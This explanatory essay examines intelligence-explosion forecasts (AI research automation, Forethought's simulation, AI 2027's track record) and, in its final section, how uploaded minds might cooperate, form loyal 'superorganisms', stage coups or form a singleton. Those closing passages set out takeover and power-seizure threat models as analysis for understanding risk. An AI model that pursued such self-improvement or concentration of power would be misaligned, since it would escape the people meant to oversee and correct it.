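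In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at several indicators and reaches a similar view. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He also suggests watching the price of computing. If algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, each chip would become more valuable and prices would rise. He thinks prices might be starting to rise.

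### How well AI does research

Productivity figures reflect both what AI can do and how well people use it. Tests of AI working with little or no help give a better idea of which parts of research still need people.

AI does best when a computer can score the result. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed company reports in which models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but had low success rates on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues give the example of GPT-6, which fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

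Skill at optimisation might not be enough to keep progress going. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the best arguments against acceleration is the widespread observation that returns soon diminish when AI improves an algorithm on its own. An agent might find ten ways to speed up a training program in its first day but very few in its second week. A company would then see a burst of progress on each new problem it gave its agents, but somebody would still have to find problems worth working on.

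Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at this kind of judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. But these were separate decisions, and one bad decision among many good ones can make a project fail.

Attempts to automate whole research projects have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference, and one accepted paper doesn't show how often the system would succeed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses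 in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

The most recent independent test covers office work more than research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 report in which Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index. Calculations that treat a point on the index as a fixed amount of useful labour may therefore mislead. A model could gain several points and still need someone to check everything it does, so the value of a point might jump only when checking becomes unnecessary.

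### A threshold that could pass unnoticed

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, makes the role of checking explicit. Its criterion for feedback that grows from one development cycle to the next is:

R_AI = χ × a / h > 1

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system. h is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. (The paper writes σ for h, but σ already stands for the elasticity of substitution.)

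Suppose a small improvement would make a company's later research 3 percent more productive, but half of that gain is lost because reviewers can't keep up, while progress makes research 2 percent harder. R_AI is then 0.75, and the feedback dies out. If the company improves its code review so that 80 percent of the gain gets through, R_AI rises to 1.2, and the company crosses the threshold without building a more capable model. A code review bottleneck like the one at Anthropic could therefore hold the feedback below the threshold for a while and then disappear quite suddenly.

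Crossing the threshold might not look dramatic. With R_AI at 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, the extra progress from the feedback would take at least 1.9 years to double, however much research a company did. Rapid progress also wouldn't prove that a company had crossed the threshold, because buying more chips or hiring more people can speed up progress too.

The paper doesn't estimate R_AI today. Its simulations use values chosen to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. They reach a capability level that stands for broadly competent AI in 24 years without feedback, about 21 years with feedback that never crosses the threshold, and about 13 years with feedback that crosses it only modestly and for a limited time. These aren't forecasts, but they show that a brief, modest crossing can greatly shorten the time to reach that level.

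Feedback below the threshold can still speed up software progress. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, if outside inputs kept growing at a steady rate and the three factors continued to multiply to 0.56, software progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback. If staff account for only a third of research effort, it would be about 1.2 times as fast. Both figures follow from the equations but are not in the paper. Progress would not keep speeding up by itself in either case, and it would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

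### Measurements that would settle it

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on an expert workshop there, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all the evidence available to outsiders comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. CSET warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

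Cunningham and colleagues list what they would most like the companies to publish. The training compute of models released since 2024 would show how fast software is improving, and could settle whether threefold or tenfold a year is closer. A breakdown of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers would show how much a gain in labour is worth. They also want direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances it produces. This would be more useful than the share of code it writes, if companies could agree on what counts as an advance and who made it.

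More data may be available soon. Anthropic plans to publish its new measures regularly, and OpenAI says that companies should have to track their progress publicly. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to regulators and outside auditors. Standard reports would make companies easier to compare. At present, one company reports the share of work that AI leads and another reports agent-workdays, and nobody can convert between the two.

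Measuring the missing middle factor would take an experiment, because the calculation depends on how much a *better* AI adds, and most productivity studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same computing for experiments, and compare their research results after a few months. If the models were five points apart on the index, the 15 percent threshold would correspond to about 2.2 times as much research effort in the teams with the newer model, and the 9 percent estimate to about 1.5 times. Research results are noisy, so the company would need many teams to distinguish the two, and it would have to withhold its best model from some of them for months while its competitors used theirs.

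## What the forecasts assume and how they have fared

Until companies publish better measurements, forecasts of an intelligence explosion have to rely partly on judgement. One example is Forethought's simulation of a software-driven explosion, by Davidson and Houlden, which starts on the day AI can do all of AI research and holds the stock of chips fixed. It gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress will then happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years' worth will.

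A year of progress here means a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024, counting gains from both software and chips. Forethought attributes half of that pace to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, the step from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT took about three years.

### Three inputs and a simulation

The *initial speed-up* is how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research. Forethought imagines a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In its simple economic model, the extra researchers speed up progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking a further 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold in total. Five AI researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10-fold when asked for the overall effect, and about 28-fold when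 asked about each source of gain separately. Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. The median is lower than most of the estimates, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements.

Forethought estimates the *returns to research effort* (r) by adjusting the figure for computer vision, much as it did in its earlier report. Its median is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

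The *distance to the ceiling* is how far software can still improve. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Software would then have to become about 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning, though the true figure might be anywhere from 100 to a million.

Software could also surpass human learning. More data might bring a gain of 10 to 100,000 times, better data 3 to 300 times, and designs that a biological brain can't use 3 to 100 times. Multiplying these and a few other factors gives a total gain of 10^4 to 10^14. Forethought considers the upper figure too high and lowers it to 10^10. Including the gains needed to match human learning brings its range to 10^6 to 10^16, or 6 to 16 years of progress.

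The simulation then doubles software quality again and again, using this rule:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles, with a median of 0.3. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount and reaches zero at the ceiling. The computer repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and the headline probabilities are the shares of runs in which enough progress happens within a year.

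### Which input drives the result

The next table shows how many years of AI progress happen in the first year after full automation, changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their medians. The figures do not appear in the paper. They are calculated from the published rule, counting eight doublings of software as one year of progress.

| Input and values tried | Lowest value | Median | Highest value |
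|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research effort (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1.0 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| Distance to the ceiling (6, 11, 16 years) | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Effect of more researchers, p (0.15, 0.3, 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.4 years | 4.5 years |

In the median run, software progress hardly accelerates after the initial jump. r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and by then progress is only about a third faster than at the start. If it had stayed at eight times the old pace, the first year would still have contained four years of progress. So the 60 percent forecast depends mostly on the initial speed-up. With everything else at its median, a speed-up of about fivefold is enough to fit three years of progress into one.

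Making ten years of progress in one year requires r to stay high and the ceiling to be more than ten years of progress away. In the run where r starts at 3.6, ten years of software progress takes less than three months.

Every run of the simulation sets the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing at exactly 1. If it is close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, 900 times as much research labour on the same chips would achieve very little. The 60 percent figure is therefore too high for anyone who takes this possibility seriously. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses to check the safety of the new systems or to understand what they are doing.

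Forethought tested two other changes to the model. Allowing for the time needed to retrain AI barely changes the probabilities. Letting AI's contribution build up over five years, instead of arriving all at once, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 20 to about 30 percent. But that version also uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling, so the increase doesn't show that gradual automation is more explosive.

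### Guesses in a formal model

In the published discussion of the paper, one critic objected that its length, growth equations and random simulations make it look much better supported than it is. The critic's main example was the estimate that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could help by a factor of 3 to 30. The critic asked why the factor could not be 300, or three million. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer, and a reader who sees only the headline probabilities won't know that they depend on such a guess.

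Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and most of the paper goes into estimating its inputs from several angles. He agreed that the ceiling was especially uncertain, since part of the estimate came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting exactly how big the explosion would be. But he defended writing down the ranges, because this lets others change them and see what happens.

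He is right about that. When another reader questioned the ceiling in the discussion, Davidson raised its upper limit by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points. The critic's example therefore matters for the most dramatic forecasts but not much for the 60 percent. That figure depends more on the initial speed-up, which is based heavily on guesses by a handful of AI researchers.

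One wrong input can throw a forecast far off, as older models by Ajeya Cotra and by Davidson show. A retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that both models were close on spending and the price of computing, but had algorithms improving by 30 percent a year when the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the lower rate gives a fourfold gain and the higher rate a gain of more than 200-fold. Cotra had said that she was least sure about this input.

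### From an automated coder to superintelligence

Forethought's simulation doesn't predict when AI research will be automated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to put dates on the whole process. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year.

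Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a later note that 2027 was their single most likely year for this, and that their medians were somewhat later. People often treat the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that it would happen in that year. Eli Lifland, one of the colleagues, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

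The group's current model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with an *automated coder*, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define as an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.
2. AI acquires research taste, which is the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same chips. Lifland's estimate is that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times that of a typical researcher.
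3. AI can do all of AI research, and the feedback loop carries it on to superintelligence.

For the later stages, the original 2025 forecast relied less on r than Forethought did and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. If they would need 20 years, for example, and AI made research 20 times as fast throughout, the work would take one year. Forethought's simulation gives only about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than that forecast's median.

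Lifland and colleagues used to rely on METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. They now prefer *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. A simple version of this method assumes that the part of uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The table shows what these estimates imply, and what happens if one of them changes.

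| Assumption | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| The part above 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

All of these alternatives have some support. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study that it thinks underestimated the effect, while Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4. Even if the assumption of steady doubling is right, plausible inputs therefore give arrival dates for the automated coder that span about 20 months.

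Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue, and got dates similar to those from uplift and time horizons. Kokotajlo considers this some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledge that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

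### How AI 2027 has fared

A detailed scenario has the advantage that people can check it. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The results varied a lot:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The real score was 74.5 percent.
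- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's dates. But they grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.
- The leading company was supposed to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real lead among American companies looked more like zero to two months.

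The small lead weakens at least the simplest form of the claim that one superintelligent agent could dominate a civilisation, because it gives the leader less time to get further ahead.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent gave too much weight to benchmarks and data centres. AI's effect on the speed of research, which matters most for an explosion, had scored only 17 percent. One of the graders replied that the score was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out. That is a fair explanation, but it also means the scenario started from an estimate that the group now thinks was too high.

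By August, the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and used 75 percent for its own forecasts. Some of this improvement may come from a change in method, because the new grading leaves out the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench. The scenario's mid-2026 section did worse than its early-2026 section because it described China merging its AI companies' work into one national effort, and there was no sign of this.

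The grading also covers only the run-up to the explosion. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But this method stretches the whole calendar by one factor, and events in 2025 and 2026 could not test whether AI would get from automated coding to superintelligence in a year. Accurate forecasts of data centres and benchmarks would not show that a forecaster's estimate of r was correct.

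Other forecasters also had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey run by the AI Digest. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, predicting 88 percent when the actual score was 81 percent, but underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

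Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a larger error, an underestimate. Its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. This led him to expect faster progress in 2026.

### Dates that keep moving

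The group's dates have moved back and forth by years. The group revised its model in December 2025, and The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* then reported a new forecast of superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was then late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that median forward to mid-2028, and the August update made only small changes. On 10 November 2026, the group published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

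Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in one quarter, while his median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was only about one year. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, but anyone planning around a particular date should expect it to move again.

The November update followed a report by METR staff on the pace of development inside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), writes that such updates go in the right direction but that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, and would be surprised if nothing close to such an AI appeared by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also argues that much of the evidence had been available for months, so people were partly correcting for their own late reaction.

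The forecasts of the AI Futures Project are also conditional. Since August 2026, they have described what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. If companies did slow it, AI arriving later than forecast would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

### Different questions

Much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters comes from comparing answers to different questions.

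| Source | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2025 | Software alone fits at least three years of AI progress into one | AI already does all AI research | About 60% |
| METR's pilot study, 2025 | The pace of AI progress triples by 2029 | None | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% (medians) |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 | None | About 60% |
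| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (medians) |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The experts and superforecasters in METR's pilot had to consider both whether AI would automate enough research in time and how much progress would then speed up. Forethought's 60 percent estimate covers only what happens after automation.

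The two forecasts are easy to reconcile. If the pace can triple only after full automation, and Forethought is right about what follows, then the experts' 20 percent implies about a 33 percent chance of full automation in time, and the superforecasters' 8 percent implies about 13 percent. But the pilot is from 2025, so its participants hadn't seen the evidence that led other forecasters to shorten their timelines in 2026.

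Clark's forecast, which The Decoder reported in May 2026, is about the automation of AI research, and automation doesn't guarantee faster progress. Multiplying his 60 percent by Forethought's 60 percent gives about a 36 percent chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028 and that three years of progress then happen in one. That is well above the pilot's medians, but both 60 percent figures are largely judgement. Clark works at Anthropic, which gives him better information than most people but also a reason to be optimistic.

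The Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagrees with Clark less than it first appears to, because its definition requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the last occupation to meet that standard sets the date. AI research could be automated decades earlier if the resulting acceleration stayed narrow. If it quickly led to superintelligence, the panel's definition would be met soon afterwards. Someone whose median is 2050 therefore can't also think a broad explosion is likely in the next few years. The institute warns that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

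## Uploaded minds as the first fast workforce

The forecasts so far are about AI, but the first fast workforce could in principle consist of uploaded human minds. Enough fast copies of good researchers could speed up work on AI, on chips or on their own minds, and so start an intelligence explosion. An upload would begin with one person's values, skills and loyalties, so we can say more about how its copies would compete, cooperate or seize power than about how an unknown AI would.

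### What an upload would need

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

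Making an upload starts with a scan. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion connections (synapses). To map them, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next. They can also swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can pick out the synapses. Both methods destroy the brain.

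Besides the wiring, researchers need to know how each type of neuron responds to signals and how experience changes its connections, because two neurons with the same connections can behave differently. They also need a computer powerful enough to run the simulated brain, and a virtual or robotic body for it to control.

Uploading a mind doesn't require knowing how the brain produces thoughts. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared uploading to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she understands the language it is written in. He thought uploads might therefore come before human-level AI if designing intelligence from scratch turned out to be very hard.

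Once a mind is a file, its operator can copy it, pause it, run it faster on better hardware or return it to an earlier saved state. The copies need no childhood or training. Suppose a company uploads one good researcher and runs 1,000 copies at ten times human speed. In a year they do 10,000 person-years of work. Ten thousand ordinary employees would do as much, but each copy has ten years to think instead of one, which helps with problems whose steps must be solved in order. If the company also kept restarting the copies from a rested state, each could work all 8,760 hours of the year instead of about 2,000, and the total would rise to about 44,000 person-years.

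The copies would still be less useful in some ways than 10,000 different researchers. They would share the same training and blind spots, and a laboratory experiment that takes a week would feel to them like ten weeks.

The first uploads would also be very expensive. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because the state of its synapses would fill 3 to 5 petabytes of memory. Such a machine probably couldn't run an upload at ten times human speed. It has to update every neuron once per 100 microseconds of brain time. At ten times human speed, that leaves 10 microseconds per update, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. Five times human speed allows 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals.

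With 20,000 chips per upload, at $2 per chip-hour, the 1,000 copies would cost about $350 billion a year. If they ran at five times human speed, each person-year of work would cost about $70 million. These figures are reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because an AI model produced most of the appendix behind the memo's chip estimate. But even at a tenth of the estimated cost, uploads would be far more expensive than people.

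A thousandfold fall in cost would bring a person-year down to $70,000 and completely change the economics. The memo cites an estimate that matching the brain's mental work takes about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed emulation needs, so a fall of this size isn't absurd. According to the memo, however, it is doubtful that a compressed upload would keep behaving like the same person over months or years.

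### Hanson's crowded labour market

Hanson assumes that uploads have become cheap and asks what happens to wages. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind being copied, provided that each copy would find its life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $200,000 a year, and a copy would accept life on $30,000, including the rent on its computer. An investor lends the copy its start-up costs, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. The extra lawyers push wages down, but the deal remains good for both sides until the wage nears $30,000. By then there are more lawyers than ever, but most human lawyers have lost their jobs.

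Only a few uploads need to think this way, as long as there are too many of them to agree to limit their numbers and keep wages high. The same would happen in other professions, because investors would also lend copies the money to learn a new trade. If scanning is expensive and copying is cheap, Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs.

Copying would also change what the typical worker wants. The uploads who multiply would be those willing to work for low wages, who value life even when it is hard and don't much mind if a copy runs out of money and has to stop. Such an upload would see the end of a copy as like forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, uploads will give up any pleasure that takes more from their productivity than it adds.

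Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so a person who owned shares in the companies lending to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. Hanson concluded that uploading could make almost everyone better off. But many people own little besides their ability to work, and they would depend on governments to tax uploads and share the proceeds. Hanson recommended such a tax if the alternative was a ban, but admitted that political systems often fail to reach such deals.

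Hanson's scenario is a world of fierce competition with no single ruler. He thought uploads were unlikely to take over by force, for the same reason that short people don't rise up and kill the tall. Short people can't easily coordinate, they have tall friends, and they know that another group might be next. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people.

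The comparison with short people doesn't work very well for copies, because short people don't share memories or a plan and can't check one another's loyalty. Billions of copies of a few dozen people would be more like a few dozen enormous clans, and Hanson himself expected some of these clans to be very loyal.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) assumes the same fall in wages but expects loyal groups of copies to win the competition. He calls such a group a *superorganism* if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, which for an upload mostly means accepting deletion.

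An upload's willingness to be deleted would be worth a lot of money. A group could save a worker's state when she is rested and interested in her work, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An upload who cares about her own survival would try to escape the arrangement.

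Training would benefit even more. A group could teach a million copies of the same person by different methods, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next generation. It could also try changes to the emulation itself that mimic drugs or surgery. Most of these would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments are affordable only if the group can delete the failures and reuse their computers. (They would also be monstrous if copies can suffer.)

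The group can solve the problem of loyalty in a similar way. It puts copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged temptations, and inspects their software. When it finds a state it trusts, it makes every new copy from that state, so they all start with the same motives. Experience might change a copy's values later, so the group replaces each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work. The group can then run as many workers as its hardware allows, all of whom trust each other without courts or police.

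People willing to agree to this may not be hard to find. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might care more about a cause than about themselves. A soldier who would die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

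The superorganisms then outbid everyone else for computers. If an ordinary upload earns $30,000 and spends all of it on computing, a superorganism that earns $33,000 from the same computer can offer $31,000 in rent. The ordinary upload can't pay that much and has to stop running.

A government could forbid all this, but in Shulman's scenario the economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every two weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms three months before a rival with an equal economy would have an economy about 90 times as large by the time the rival allowed them. Other countries would have to follow quickly or risk a neighbour powerful enough to disarm them.

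Within a country, copies of one trusted upload could staff the whole army, bureaucracy and police force, with a watcher for every resident if the rulers wanted one. Dictators who depend on human soldiers and officials run the risk that some might refuse an order or join a coup. Loyal copies would greatly reduce that risk. Shulman points out that such a force could defend a liberal constitution just as reliably as it could maintain a permanent tyranny.

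He also imagines a war between a country of superorganisms and a country of individuals. Each could destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while superorganisms would lose only hardware that they could replace with the spoils of war, so only the superorganisms are willing to attack.

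This contrast is overstated, because individual uploads with backups in a safe place would lose only their recent memories and so might also be willing to fight. A superorganism that had lost 90 percent of its hardware would also be defenceless against any third country. Still, an army whose soldiers don't fear deletion would plausibly take risks that human armies wouldn't.

Loyal copies could also produce a singleton by agreement. Two rival states might want a treaty against some dangerous technology but fear that inspectors would spy on them. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams with trusted copies from each side. Team members could send only short, public messages, and any of them could raise the alarm. After each inspection, the states would restore them to an earlier saved version so that they took no secrets home. If enough states joined, the inspection system would amount to a single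 world authority, created without conquest.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that evolution and competition have so far produced strongly shared values only on small scales. A brain is more unified than a family, and a firm is more unified than a nation. This pattern is good evidence about people, who differ in their genes and upbringing. Copies start out identical, so it is weaker evidence about them, at least until they have had time to grow apart.

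He expects the copies to grow apart. In a large mind, values may be bound up with skills and habits rather than stored in a small file that every part can share. Copies that adapt to different jobs would then also come to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could be difficult. Shulman proposes replacing copies before they change, but a copy restored to last month's state forgets everything it has learned since. A police officer whose memory was reset every week would be incorruptible, but she would never solve a complicated case. She could leave herself notes, but anyone who could tamper with them could mislead her.

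Frequent replacement also hurts innovation. If one copy spends a year learning chip design and another spends it learning tax law, nobody may know how to combine them into a single mind with both skills. A group that insists on one template then has to discard what one of them learned. Shulman allows new saved states after a copy has learned something, so a group could keep a separate template for each profession. But then it has to test the loyalty of each new template, and the more its copies learn, the less it can rely on earlier tests. Hanson is right that a group has to give something up for perfect loyalty, and it gives up more on longer jobs.

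He also suspects that pushing people further towards total devotion would make them worse in some other way, perhaps less mentally agile, because evolution has already adapted humans to work in loyal teams. There isn't much evidence either way. Shulman could answer that he wants to select unusual people rather than remake ordinary ones.

In the most damaging part of his reply, Hanson argues that ordinary property rights and trade would capture most of the gains Shulman describes. Before a copy exists, the original can agree by contract that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its own expenses. A company could then use short-lived copies without needing anyone's devotion. An economy of uploads would need property rights anyway, to stop people from stealing or enslaving each other's copies, so applying them within a family of copies would take little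 extra effort. If this is right, superorganisms lose most of their market advantage, which was the reason to expect them to take over by competition alone.

But contracts only work where somebody enforces them. No court can hold two armed states to a treaty or make the members of a coup keep their promises to each other. Loyalty would be most valuable in these situations, which matter more for the claim about power than wages do.

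Hanson concludes that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's, but nowhere near the size of a civilisation. He later conceded that in many kinds of work, all the workers might be copies of one intensively trained upload and would find it a bit easier to agree on values, but he sees no reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales. Soldiering is also a kind of work, however, and if the cheapest good army consists of copies of one soldier, a country could end up with such an army by saving on training costs. Whoever commanded that soldier's loyalty could then control the country. Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that competition would produce one ruler for the whole world, but his reply gives much less reason to dismiss the danger of a coup.

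### Why uploads might want a single ruler

Writers on power offer several general reasons for a leading agent to suppress its rivals, and uploads would have another. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition without central control could gradually eliminate everything people value, including happiness, humour and conscious experience, while producing ever more capable minds, and that only a singleton could prevent this. In *Ems Evolve* (2017), Bayesian Investor calls the paper the most serious account of the worry, and doesn't share the fear but finds Bostrom so cautious that it is hard to disagree with anything he wrote.

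Copying makes the danger urgent because uploads that spend everything on making copies would soon outnumber the rest. Suppose half of all uploads do this, while the other half spend 5 percent of their income on music and friends. If the first group doubles every two weeks and the second grows 5 percent more slowly, the second group falls to less than a third of the population in a year and to about one in 8,000 in ten years. If doubling took 25 years, roughly a human generation, the decline to one in 8,000 would take about 6,500 years.

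One country can't stop this by rationing copies or subsidising leisure, because countries without such rules would outgrow it. Shulman adds that competition would push groups to make risky changes to their own minds, such as one that made them more productive but slightly more likely to go insane. If the competition spread into space, the colonists who spent nearly everything on expanding faster would win and leave little for anyone to enjoy. He therefore thinks uploads would try to create a singleton, if they could, before they spread too far apart for one to be possible.

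So an upload with a large lead might want to stop everyone else from copying freely if she valued something that competition destroys, even without any wish to rule or fear of attack.

The strength of this reason depends partly on what competition would destroy. Friendship and curiosity may make people better at their jobs, and if so, those traits would survive. It also depends on whether property rights hold. If they did, the music lovers could live on their investments indefinitely, with as much music as before, though they would be a shrinking share of the population. Hanson foresaw rich but marginal families of this kind. For Bostrom's outcome to occur, the majority must eventually take the music lovers' property or outbid them for everything they need.

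The argument also doesn't establish who should be in charge. A treaty with joint inspections would control copying as well as a conqueror would, and a leader who is convinced that the world's values depend on her ruling it has an obvious self-interest that could bias her judgment.

### The first upload and its hardware

Bostrom also worried about a single upload that keeps improving its own intelligence and then imposes its values on the world. This may be less dangerous than an AI doing the same thing, because an upload would start with human values and would depend on a computer that belongs to someone else.

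*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts the point about values, describing an upload as more or less an aligned AI, meaning one that wants roughly what people want. But it warns that such a person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Human values have included plenty of cruelty and ambition, and no one has yet faced the temptations of existing as a thousand copies.

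The upload might not be quite the same person, either. The memo on the AI transition notes that common drugs and small genetic differences alter personality, so small errors in an emulation might produce someone who was effectively drunk or insane. An upload who then modified herself to become much more intelligent would be making a far larger change, and nobody could predict its effect on her values.

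The hardware gives other people power over the upload. The early machine in the memo's estimate would fill much of a data centre, and its owner could pause the upload, copy it or restore an earlier, more cooperative version. Hanson noted that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, and that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves. What looked like a takeover by uploads could therefore be a takeover by the computers' owners, with the uploads working for them.

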